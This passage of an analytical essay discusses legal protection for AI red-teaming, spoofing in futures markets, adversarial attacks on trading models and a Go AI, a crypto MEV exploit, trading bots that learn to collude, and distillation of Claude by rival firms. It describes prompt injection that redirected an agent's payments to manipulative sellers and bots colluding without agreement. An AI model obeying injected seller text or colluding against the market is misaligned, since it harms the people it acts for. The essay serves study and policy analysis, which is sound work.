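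Defenders of red teaming can reply that its purpose is to test defences, not to forecast crime. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, so they assumed a strong attacker who knows the design. Assuming such an attacker is standard practice in computer security. It makes sense when testing a claim that a defence is robust, because one successful attack refutes the claim, whether or not a criminal would have looked for it.

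There is also good reason not to rely too much on today's attacks staying simple. Bullwinkel and colleagues think real attackers avoid demanding methods because most models are easy to jailbreak. If so, the attackers' behaviour partly reflects weak defences. The spammer in the 2004 experiment added padding only because the filter blocked the original message. A company that blocks simple requests should expect some of its attackers to give up and others to try the red team's methods.

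But a worst case is a poor guide to dividing a company's budget. A weakness that takes an expert three weeks to exploit for a $50 gain matters less than one that any customer can trigger by accident. For budgeting, a red team's most useful figure may be the cost of a successful attack, which the company can compare with the attacker's gain. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the practical goal of security is to raise that cost, ideally well above the gain.

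A direct test of red teams' predictions would compare the weaknesses they report with the ones criminals later use, but none of these three studies did this. The 2025 contest does offer some evidence that testers can predict weaknesses in systems they haven't attacked, because attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on others too. Such predictions are useful because a company can repair a weakness without knowing who would have used it.

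### Testing without a contract

White hats who find such weaknesses without an invitation face more legal risk than contestants do. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To qualify, someone has to access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to improve security. Finding flaws to extort the owner doesn't qualify, even if the person calls it research.

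The department also said that breaking a website's terms of service isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. So a researcher who only jailbreaks a chatbot on an ordinary account probably has little to fear from federal prosecutors. But as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out, the policy doesn't affect civil claims, so a company could still sue.

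The policy also fits some AI research badly. Someone who checks whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice is looking for a serious fault that isn't obviously a security flaw. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, says the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

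Researchers also asked for protection under copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 refused one for research into whether generative AI produces biased, sexually explicit or infringing material.

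According to the Federal Register (2024), the head of the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption from Section 1201 wouldn't help. A company could still close their accounts. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency supported an exemption. It thought the law didn't cover most of the activities in question, but that certain prompts might violate it.

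The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the refusal as a clarification that these research methods don't violate Section 1201. That seems a little optimistic, given the agency's doubt about some prompts, but the reasoning would help a researcher more than a refusal without explanation. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round in June 2026 and issued its notice of proposed rules on 28 October.

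If the main problem is the companies' control, the most direct solution is for them to change their rules. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked them for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed the company's rules for reporting flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*.

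Longpre and colleagues said that companies had already suspended researchers without warning or a chance to appeal. Drawing on informal discussions with colleagues, they also said that researchers who fear suspension may test a harmless prompt instead of a dangerous one, or share a finding only with friends. These discussions are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the incentive is plausible, since a researcher who loses access to a model can't keep studying it.

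One objection to protecting researchers' accounts is that criminals would call themselves researchers too. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies either let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account, or leave moderation as it is but give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Vetting makes it harder for criminals to get protection, but it also excludes capable researchers who have no institution. Appeals treat researchers with and without institutions more equally, but they come after a suspension has interrupted the work.

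A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, proposed a larger plan. It includes a standard form for reporting flaws and a central organisation to pass each report to every affected company. The 2025 contest supports the case for such an organisation, because a researcher who finds an attack on one model and tells only its developer may leave others exposed. The organisation would itself be an attractive target, since it would hold descriptions of attacks that still worked.

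### The position in 2026

Companies have adopted parts of this on their own terms. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard, optional safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, to waive some of their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that it covers only systems that the company owns or controls.

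CyberScoop reported that month that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control. OpenAI chose outside testers through an application process and commissioned their work, for some as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy let outsiders look for vulnerabilities but do no more than was needed to prove one existed. It also barred them from telling anyone else about a vulnerability without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. Delaying publication is reasonable while a flaw can still be exploited, but it also gives the company some control over when bad news comes out.

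New US state laws haven't filled the gap. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, examined ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. All ten, including the four that had become law, regulate large developers and neither make researchers liable nor give them a safe harbour. Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers one more reason to refuse requests that look like hacking, even from people with permission.

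Disclose.io calls this an inference. The laws concern catastrophes, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and AI companies were already refusing many hacking requests before the bills existed. Connecticut's law handles the problem best, because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not an attack under that law, though the developer has no obligation to help with one.

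A company's permission also covers only the systems it controls. This became important when an OpenAI test in July 2026 reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) addresses proposals for regulation prompted by this and other breaches at AI companies. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that by October lawmakers and lawyers were debating whether the federal hacking law applies to a company whose AI agents break into other people's systems.

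### The extortionist who collected bounties

One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September 2026 report makes it harder to sort people into white hats and criminals. This person claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. They also appeared to collect other people's bug reports to learn about particular targets. The claim about the payments is plausible, because a bounty programme pays for valid flaws and the people running it may know very little about who reported them.

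This person wants money, but an honest bounty hunter may also work only for money. Bounties are useful partly because they give people who don't care about the company a reason to help it. If the report was accurate and the company fixed the flaw, sending it protected the company's customers, whatever else the sender did.

So it makes more sense to classify the acts. The break-ins and the extortion were attacks. Whether the reports were good-faith research depends on details that Anthropic doesn't give. If the attacker reported the same flaw they had used to steal data, the report was a way to get paid twice, and it would be very hard to argue that they had looked for the flaw primarily to improve security. If they reported an unrelated flaw and never used it, the report alone might look much like a white hat's.

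A safe harbour should therefore protect particular acts that follow its rules. If it protected anyone with a record of paid bounties, this attacker could have qualified through the $2,000 report. Vetting by universities would probably have excluded them, but it could still approve a respectable researcher who also steals data.

Who reported a flaw still matters for deciding what to do next. If a company learns that one of its bounty hunters is extorting it, it should stop trusting their other reports and close their account, even if every flaw they reported was real. This is hard to learn in time, because the report describes the flaw but not what the sender has done with it. Before paying, the company can at least search its logs for anyone who used the flaw before the report arrived.

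## When does a competing trading bot become an adversary?

Traders on an exchange know that other traders have opposing aims, whereas the extortionist who collected bounties had to hide their intent to harm the companies. When a trader sells shortly before the price falls, the buyer takes the loss that the seller would have taken, and this is usually legal.

Many traders are now programs that predict prices partly from what other traders do, so competitors supply some of their inputs. If opposing aims were enough to make someone an adversary, everyone in the market would be one, and the word wouldn't distinguish an attack from ordinary competition.

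### How a bot reads the market

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). One of the busiest is for the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract traded in Chicago whose value follows an index of large American companies. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, describes this order book in its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015). Prices move in steps called ticks, each worth $12.50 per contract. The book shows the total quantity at each of the ten best bid prices and the ten best ask prices, so traders typically can't pick out individual orders.

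If far more contracts are for sale than people want to buy, the price may be about to fall. Human traders and many automated ones watch for this. A machine-learning system can learn the pattern from past order books and the price changes that followed. Every order that a rival places or cancels then becomes an input to the system's model, so an attacker can change that input with just a trading account, without breaking into any system.

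A simple measure of the pressure on the price is

imbalance = (bids − asks) / (bids + asks)

which runs from −1, when everyone is selling, to 1, when everyone is buying. Suppose there are bids for 500 contracts and asks for 500, so the imbalance is 0. A hundred of those asks belong to a trader who would like a better price. This trader enters bids for another 4,500 contracts, intending to cancel them. The imbalance rises to (5,000 − 500) / (5,000 + 500), or about 0.82. A bot that buys whenever the imbalance is above 0.5 now buys the trader's hundred contracts. The trader then cancels the false bids, which leaves the bot with contracts it bought because of demand that didn't exist.

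Spoofing means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. If a spoofer misleads a trading bot into buying a hundred contracts like the E-mini and the price then drops by one tick, the bot loses $1,250, so the spoofer has to repeat the trick many times to make much money. Slightly more than 1,000 false bids would have been enough to push the imbalance past 0.5, but the spoofer doesn't know the bot's threshold.

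False bids are risky because someone might accept them. If the price suddenly dropped, the spoofer could be left with 4,500 unwanted contracts. This risk limits the spoofer just as the penalty for extra words limited the simulated spammer. The spoofer can reduce the risk by bidding a few ticks below the best price, where other traders can see the bids but are unlikely to accept them.

### Outguessing and deceiving

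If a rival correctly guesses that the bot is about to buy and deliberately buys first, the bot has to pay more. But the rival's order is a genuine attempt to buy and could make money even if everyone understood it perfectly, whereas the false bids make money only if someone misreads them.

One reasonable test is whether a tactic would still be profitable if the other side understood it. If it wouldn't, the trader is influencing the other side's model as well as competing in the same market, and counts as an adversary. The test doesn't determine whether the tactic is wrong. A poker bluff also works only if someone misreads it, and the rules allow it. Exchanges also permit some concealment, such as "iceberg" orders, which display only part of their quantity but, unlike spoof orders, don't supply false information.

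US law forbids spoofing in futures markets by name. According to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, the government has to prove that the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. Traders cancel honest orders all the time because prices change, so two traders can place and cancel identical orders and only one of them will have broken the law. Similarly, Anthropic couldn't establish the toxin researchers' intent.

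The best reason for the ban on spoofing is that the order book is useful to everyone only while most of the orders in it are genuine. If spoofing were normal, traders would stop believing large orders, including the genuine ones. Anyone who buys while the false bids are in place may also pay too much, so the harm isn't limited to bots that trade on imbalance. Someone could argue that those bots deserve little sympathy when they misread other people's intentions, since they were trying to profit from them.

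### Sarao and the spoofers since

Navinder Singh Sarao traded the E-mini from London as the only employee of his own company. He admitted to the findings in the *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2016), which explain his methods in detail.

Sarao's main program placed four to six large sell orders, generally starting at least three or four ticks above the best asking price. When the market moved, the program moved the orders in about half a second to keep them at a safe distance. Together, the orders averaged about 2,000 contracts with a face value of $129 million. Sarao turned on the program 3,653 times and placed 19,888 orders with it, of which only 90 were even partly filled. The price fell by slightly more than one tick on average while the program was running, and his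 genuine trades made at least 1.7 times as much per contract as when he wasn't spoofing. The court put his profits from this program at a minimum of $9.7 million.

A second program took advantage of how the exchange queues orders. The exchange fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, and an order that increases in size goes to the back. When another trader joined the queue with an order of a certain size, the program added one contract to Sarao's order, which moved it behind the new one.

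Sarao also adapted to other traders. In 2009 he complained to a programmer that people were trading against his spoof orders and costing him money. He wanted an easy way to vary the sizes of his orders, because other traders would notice if the sizes were always the same.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the E-mini fell by 3% in about three minutes and another 1.7% in the next 15 seconds, then quickly recovered. The crash spread to the main US share indices. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's program had been running for more than two hours just before the steepest fall, and had contributed to the conditions that caused it. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that how much it contributed is still disputed. The program usually moved the price by about one tick, and the price fell by well over a hundred ticks in the crash, so Sarao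 is unlikely to have caused it alone. But the same false orders can do more damage in a market that is already short of buyers.

The court ordered him to pay a $25.7 million penalty and hand over another $12.9 million, and banned him from trading for life (CFTC, 2016). In the criminal case, he was sentenced to a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

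Later spoofers have tried to separate their false orders from their real ones. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a fund manager, pleaded guilty in a case involving more than 3,000 alleged instances of spoofing. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, he allegedly placed the spoof orders through one broker and his real trades through another. He picked thinly traded shares, where a small order can move the price. Investigators said they found notes on his computer about randomising the pattern, rotating between shares and claiming not to know what spoofing was.

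The SEC (2026), which regulates US securities markets, settled in August with Frank Cerisano over a scheme that it said made about $1.1 million. His broker warned him to stop and then closed his account. The SEC alleges that he continued through other brokers, much as the banned resellers returned to Claude through new accounts.

Spoof orders can be in a different market from the trade they are meant to help. In its May 2026 *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)*, the CFTC found that Sidney Lebental, who ran a trading desk at a large bank, placed false orders in Treasury bond futures on about 50 occasions in 2019, mostly so that his real orders for Treasury bonds would fill. The two prices move together, so false demand for one affects the other. Lebental paid $200,000 and accepted a one-month trading ban without admitting or denying the findings. A bot that trades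 only bonds but uses futures prices as an input could be a victim of this kind of spoofing.

Regulators don't win every spoofing case. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to permanently drop one against an energy trading firm, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025).

### Attacks designed for trading models

Sarao chose his false orders using experience and complaints to programmers, but a researcher can calculate such orders. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) applied adversarial machine learning to models that value assets for automated traders. In image recognition, an attacker usually tries to keep the changes to a picture small so that nobody sees them. In a market, bigger changes also cost the attacker more money, so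 Goldblum and colleagues limited the size of their attacks. They also used the attacks to study how robust financial models were, and examined whether a trader could realistically make other people's systems mispredict prices.

Later that year, *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) tested a different attacker, who can alter the stream of market data before it reaches the bot. The researchers used past data to calculate a small alteration that would push a model towards the attacker's chosen prediction, even if the attacker hadn't seen the new data and knew nothing about the model. They tested it on real stock data against three prediction models, with and without knowledge of the model, and concluded that the risk was significantly higher than expected. They also found that the defences they tested had limitations.

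Tampering with a data feed and placing misleading orders call for very different defences. Someone who tampers with a feed doesn't risk having a false order filled, but has to get into the feed first, which ordinary computer security can make difficult. That security doesn't stop a trader who places misleading orders through a legitimate account.

Both papers tested models that are now outdated, so neither can show how a trading firm's current system would cope. A wrong prediction leads to a loss only if the bot acts on it, and the attacker must also be in a position to benefit. Spoofers have shown that both are possible with much cruder methods.

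### Is it fraud to outwit a predatory bot?

The Ethereum network records cryptocurrency transactions in batches called blocks. The order of transactions within a block affects the prices people get, so choosing the order can be profitable. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV).

A bot can profit at another trader's expense through a sandwich attack. It sees that the trader is about to make a large purchase and buys first, which pushes up the price. The trader then buys at the higher price, and the bot sells.

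In April 2023 two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, took about $25 million from the owners of such bots in around 12 seconds. Drawing on the judge's account, Chowdhary (2026) explains how in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*. The brothers ran a validator, a participant that approves new blocks. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which lets specialist builders assemble the blocks. A relay passes each block from the builder to the validator, which is supposed to sign a summary of the block, called a header, before seeing the contents.

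The brothers placed eight transactions as bait, and the bots prepared to sandwich them. The validator then signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and handed over the contents of the block. The brothers could then replace some of the transactions with their own before the block was final, so the bots had bought tokens but couldn't sell them at a profit. At trial, prosecutors cited a bot that had swapped $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens when the brothers interrupted it.

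Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related crimes. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the judge, Jessica Clarke, declared a mistrial in November 2025. 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says jurors told Clarke that the case was an emotional strain and that some had broken down in tears. On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers, so they won't face a second trial.

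Her reasoning was fairly narrow. Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a falsehood that matters to the recipient's decision. The header contained false fields, but the relay never checked them, so they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The bait didn't count as a misrepresentation either. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she also noted the absence of a regulated market with rules against this conduct.

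The brothers' supporters go further than the ruling. In a motion to dismiss published by Steptoe, their lawyers argued that the brothers had no fair notice that their conduct was illegal, and stressed that the alleged victims had programmed their bots to make sandwich trades. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, objected to the idea that validators commit fraud if they don't behave as an "honest validator" should. It warned that a conviction would impose a new code of conduct on everyone who runs the software and scare people away from taking part, according to DL News. The objection is serious because people should be able to find out the rules before prosecutors enforce them.

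The prosecution, however, said the brothers spent months planning to tamper with the process that everyone on the network relies on. The bots' predatory behavior does little to excuse the brothers morally, because they kept the money and left the ordinary traders whom the bots had squeezed no better off. It also seems odd to call a false statement harmless because the security check was too weak to detect it. A burglar who shows a fake pass to a guard who isn't looking still has no permission to enter. But the burglar hasn't deceived the guard, so this argument supports a different charge. Clarke left that possibility open, saying she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws the brothers weren't charged under.

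In Chicago, it would have been an offence for the brothers to place orders they meant to cancel, even if doing so wasn't fraud. The judge found "no terms of use" on Ethereum. But the bait worked much like Sarao's orders, because it made money only if the bots misread it. The brothers were therefore adversaries of the bots' owners, who were adversaries of the people they sandwiched, and the acquittal doesn't change either relationship.

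*Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that the brothers disclosed a different weakness soon afterwards, under the name "Low Carb Crusader". That looks more like the work of white hats, but as with the extortionist's bug bounties, it makes more sense to judge the disclosure and the $25 million separately.

### Bots that stop competing

Rival bots can also do harm by competing with each other too little. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025) by simulating a market in which a few informed traders know what an asset is worth, while others trade for unrelated reasons. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders, without knowing who placed each one.

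A simplified example shows why informed traders would like to limit their trading. Suppose two of them know that an asset is worth $12 more than its price, and each unit that either buys raises the price by $1. If they buy a total of Q units at the final price, they earn 12 − Q dollars per unit. When they compete, each buys 4 units and earns 4 × $4 = $16. If both bought only 3, each would earn 3 × $6 = $18. But each would then be tempted to cheat, because buying 4.5 units while the other buys 3 earns $20.25.

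People usually need an understanding with one another to resist that temptation. The simulated traders had none and couldn't send each other messages. Each used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of how profitable each action is in each situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. The traders still ended up trading less aggressively and earning more than they would have under competition.

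Dou and colleagues found two ways trading programs could learn to collude. The first, which they call artificial intelligence, occurred when prices weren't too noisy. The programs learned to treat an unexpectedly large price move as a sign that someone had traded too much, and responded by trading aggressively for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. The second, which they call artificial stupidity, occurred when prices were noisier and the programs couldn't detect cheating. A program might try a larger order a few times, lose money because of random trades by others, and stop trying it. It would then never find out that the larger order was better on average.

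In the example, neither trader is the other's adversary, since each gains from the other's restraint. The people who sell to them lose, because they get too low a price. The price also becomes less informative, because it stops $6 below the asset's value instead of $4.

It is harder to say whether the rest of the market has an adversary. The bots profit at its expense, but nobody decided to collude. The spoofing law doesn't apply because every order is genuine, and competition law generally requires an agreement, which doesn't exist here. An owner who discovers what the bots are doing and leaves them running because it is profitable is much closer to acting deliberately.

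The main criticism is that these programs are too simple to reveal much about real markets. Q-learning needs an enormous number of rounds to settle, while real markets keep changing and new competitors can enter. Better algorithms might also explore enough to discover that the larger order pays. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, argue that results which look like collusion can come from poor exploration rather than sophistication. This criticism is strong for artificial stupidity but weaker for the punishment strategies, which a more capable program might learn faster. The simulation is good evidence that collusion doesn't require an agreement, but it can't show how common such collusion is.

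### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, every opponent wants the other side to lose and may set traps. KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

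In the final version of the study, the attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings without becoming good at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. Its best-known method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo failed to detect was in danger. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

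By 2024, several of the same researchers had tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on examples of the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Newly trained attackers beat the three defended programs in 91%, 81% and 78% of games, mostly with variations on the ring. A trading bot's average profit is similarly weak evidence that it can withstand someone who has studied it. But the Go attackers could practise against a frozen copy for as long as they needed, whereas a trader usually has to experiment on a live rival with real money.

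### Shopping agents and manipulative sellers

AI agents are starting to negotiate purchases as well. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated marketplace to study this (*Magentic Marketplace*, November 2025). Agents acting for customers searched for restaurants and home-improvement services, and agents acting for businesses answered them and made offers.

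Some of the businesses tried to manipulate the customer's agent by inventing credentials, making false claims about their popularity or using prompt injection to tell it to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, while prompt injection redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the manipulative sellers. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so these results are more useful for identifying the kinds of attack to expect than for estimating how often they would succeed today.

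The sellers who invented an award were adversaries of the customer, because the invention helped them only if the agent believed it. Every seller in this market wants the customer's money, and most would prefer a higher price, but that is ordinary for sellers.

The study also found that the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. A seller could benefit from this weakness without lying. A restaurant that happens to answer quickly is just competing. But if its owner discovers the bias and starts sending hasty, overpriced offers to get in first, the plan depends on the agent's mistake, even though every offer may still be truthful.

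## Are rivals who copy a model, or artists who poison one, adversaries?

A rival AI company may want a model's answers so that it can train its own model on them. Anthropic calls this an attack when companies do it covertly and on a large scale. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing and pictures, mostly without asking, and some artists now alter their pictures to spoil the training. The artists say the AI companies took from them first, and people who defend the rivals often say the same about Anthropic.

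### Teacher and student

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) traces the method to Google researchers who used it in 2015 for image and speech recognition.

Suppose the teacher rates a photograph as 90% likely to show a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a cat. A human label would just say "dog", but the teacher's percentages also contain the information that this dog looks rather like a wolf. If the teacher gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the student gives it qᵢ, the developer adjusts the student to reduce

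−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep most of these probabilities to themselves, so outsiders use a simpler method. They send the teacher many questions, keep the best answers and train the student to produce them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

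Much distillation is routine. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics often distil commercial models for research. Toner says people largely accept the academic use as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial competitor.

Distillation can't copy a whole model. To do that, a thief has to steal the parameter file, which Toner estimates is several terabytes for a leading model. A distiller gets examples of the teacher model's output, and still needs the skill and computing power to train a student model on them.

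### Anthropic's accusations

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Its September report accused seven companies and gave totals for five:

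| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it covers only two weeks, so DeepSeek averaged roughly 860,000 exchanges a day against Moonshot's 250,000. Those two weeks may have been unusually busy. The Alibaba total is about five times the one in the June letter, though the periods overlap. Either the traffic grew a lot over the summer or Anthropic later traced much more of it to Alibaba.

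The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect the customers' exchanges.

Anthropic accuses Moonshot of secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude and displaying the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same to selected users of programming tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but Anthropic says the company later fed their conversations to Claude to produce training data.

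Some of these customers had entered information they were unlikely to want an American company to see. An engineer using Kimi revealed internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies. Someone using DeepSeek exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was sharing their data. If it didn't, they have the simplest complaint of anyone in this dispute, because Moonshot secretly gave another company the data they had trusted it with.

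### What the other side says

The accused companies have said very little. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations and that DeepSeek hadn't answered a request sent outside office hours.

In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce says that the accusations US officials made in July "lack any actual evidence". It adds that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. This second claim may well be true, but it doesn't help to show that Chinese companies are innocent.

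The July accusation was weaker than the later ones. According to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026), the White House alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Anthropic's Fable model to create Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence. Anthropic's September account is far more detailed, but it describes Moonshot relaying requests overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model. It is therefore stronger evidence for the general charge that Moonshot copied Claude than for the specific charge about Fable.

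All the September figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Other developers make similar claims. OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that people at DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini. Chan, a witness at a House hearing on China, says both companies documented campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide where the requests came from.

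Nobody has established how much the copying helped. Three US agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies they named build models. Toner doubts that it is even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and Chan points to genuine innovations in their published research. The best recent evidence that distillation matters comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It reports that Z.ai missed its November date for a new flagship model, which an anonymous source attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is one source's account of one company, and Z.ai released a smaller model in the same month.

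### Is copying an attack?

Rivals in any market have opposing aims, so it helps to ask, as with the traders, whether the tactic would still work if the other side understood it. The networks of false accounts wouldn't, because Anthropic closes them when it finds out who is behind them. If the accusations are accurate, the companies were Anthropic's adversaries because they relied on deceiving it. But they deceived it about who was asking, and the word "attack" makes it easy to forget that Anthropic has several separate complaints.

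The clearest wrong is fraud. Anthropic says the resellers who supply these accounts use false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. The owners of the cards and keys lose money whatever the buyer does with Claude's answers.

Breaking the terms of service is a different matter, normally one for the parties to the contract. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described in a paper how they had used OpenAI's models to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. According to AsiaOne, OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions. This may have been a breach, but the researchers described it publicly under their own names, which attackers don't usually do.

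The learning itself is the hardest part to object to. Reuters says distillation isn't illegal. Toner thinks using it to recreate a competitor's training data could count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but the law on this is unsettled. SenseTime's purchase is a useful test because buying transcripts doesn't require a false account. Anyone who objects to the purchase must object either to the sellers, who had logged other people's conversations, or to learning from Claude at all.

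Anthropic objects to distillation partly on safety grounds, saying that a student model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards. It also found in its own research that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the training exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is a good reason to worry about any capable model without safeguards, whether or not its developer copied another model.

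### Who took first?

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that critics called Anthropic hypocritical for its February accusations because the company had trained Claude on text scraped from the public internet. Anthropic replied that distillation is legitimate when it follows the rules for licensed and open-source technology.

The critics had a better example in Anthropic's settlement with authors who said the company had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) reported the settlement alongside the accusations. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

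The judge in that case, William Alsup, had already ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use under US copyright law, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies wasn't. Anyone who accepts his distinction between how Anthropic got the books and what it did with them should probably apply it to the distillers too. On that view, they did wrong by using false accounts, but it would take a separate argument to show that training on the answers was also wrong.

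Later rulings haven't settled whether training is acceptable. In November 2025 the High Court in London largely rejected Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator, and held that the model itself wasn't an infringing copy of the pictures. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised.

Rivals who opened accounts agreed to Anthropic's terms and then broke them, while most authors never had a chance to set any terms. This difference between the two kinds of taking both helps and hurts Anthropic, because it makes the rivals look more dishonest and the authors more wronged.

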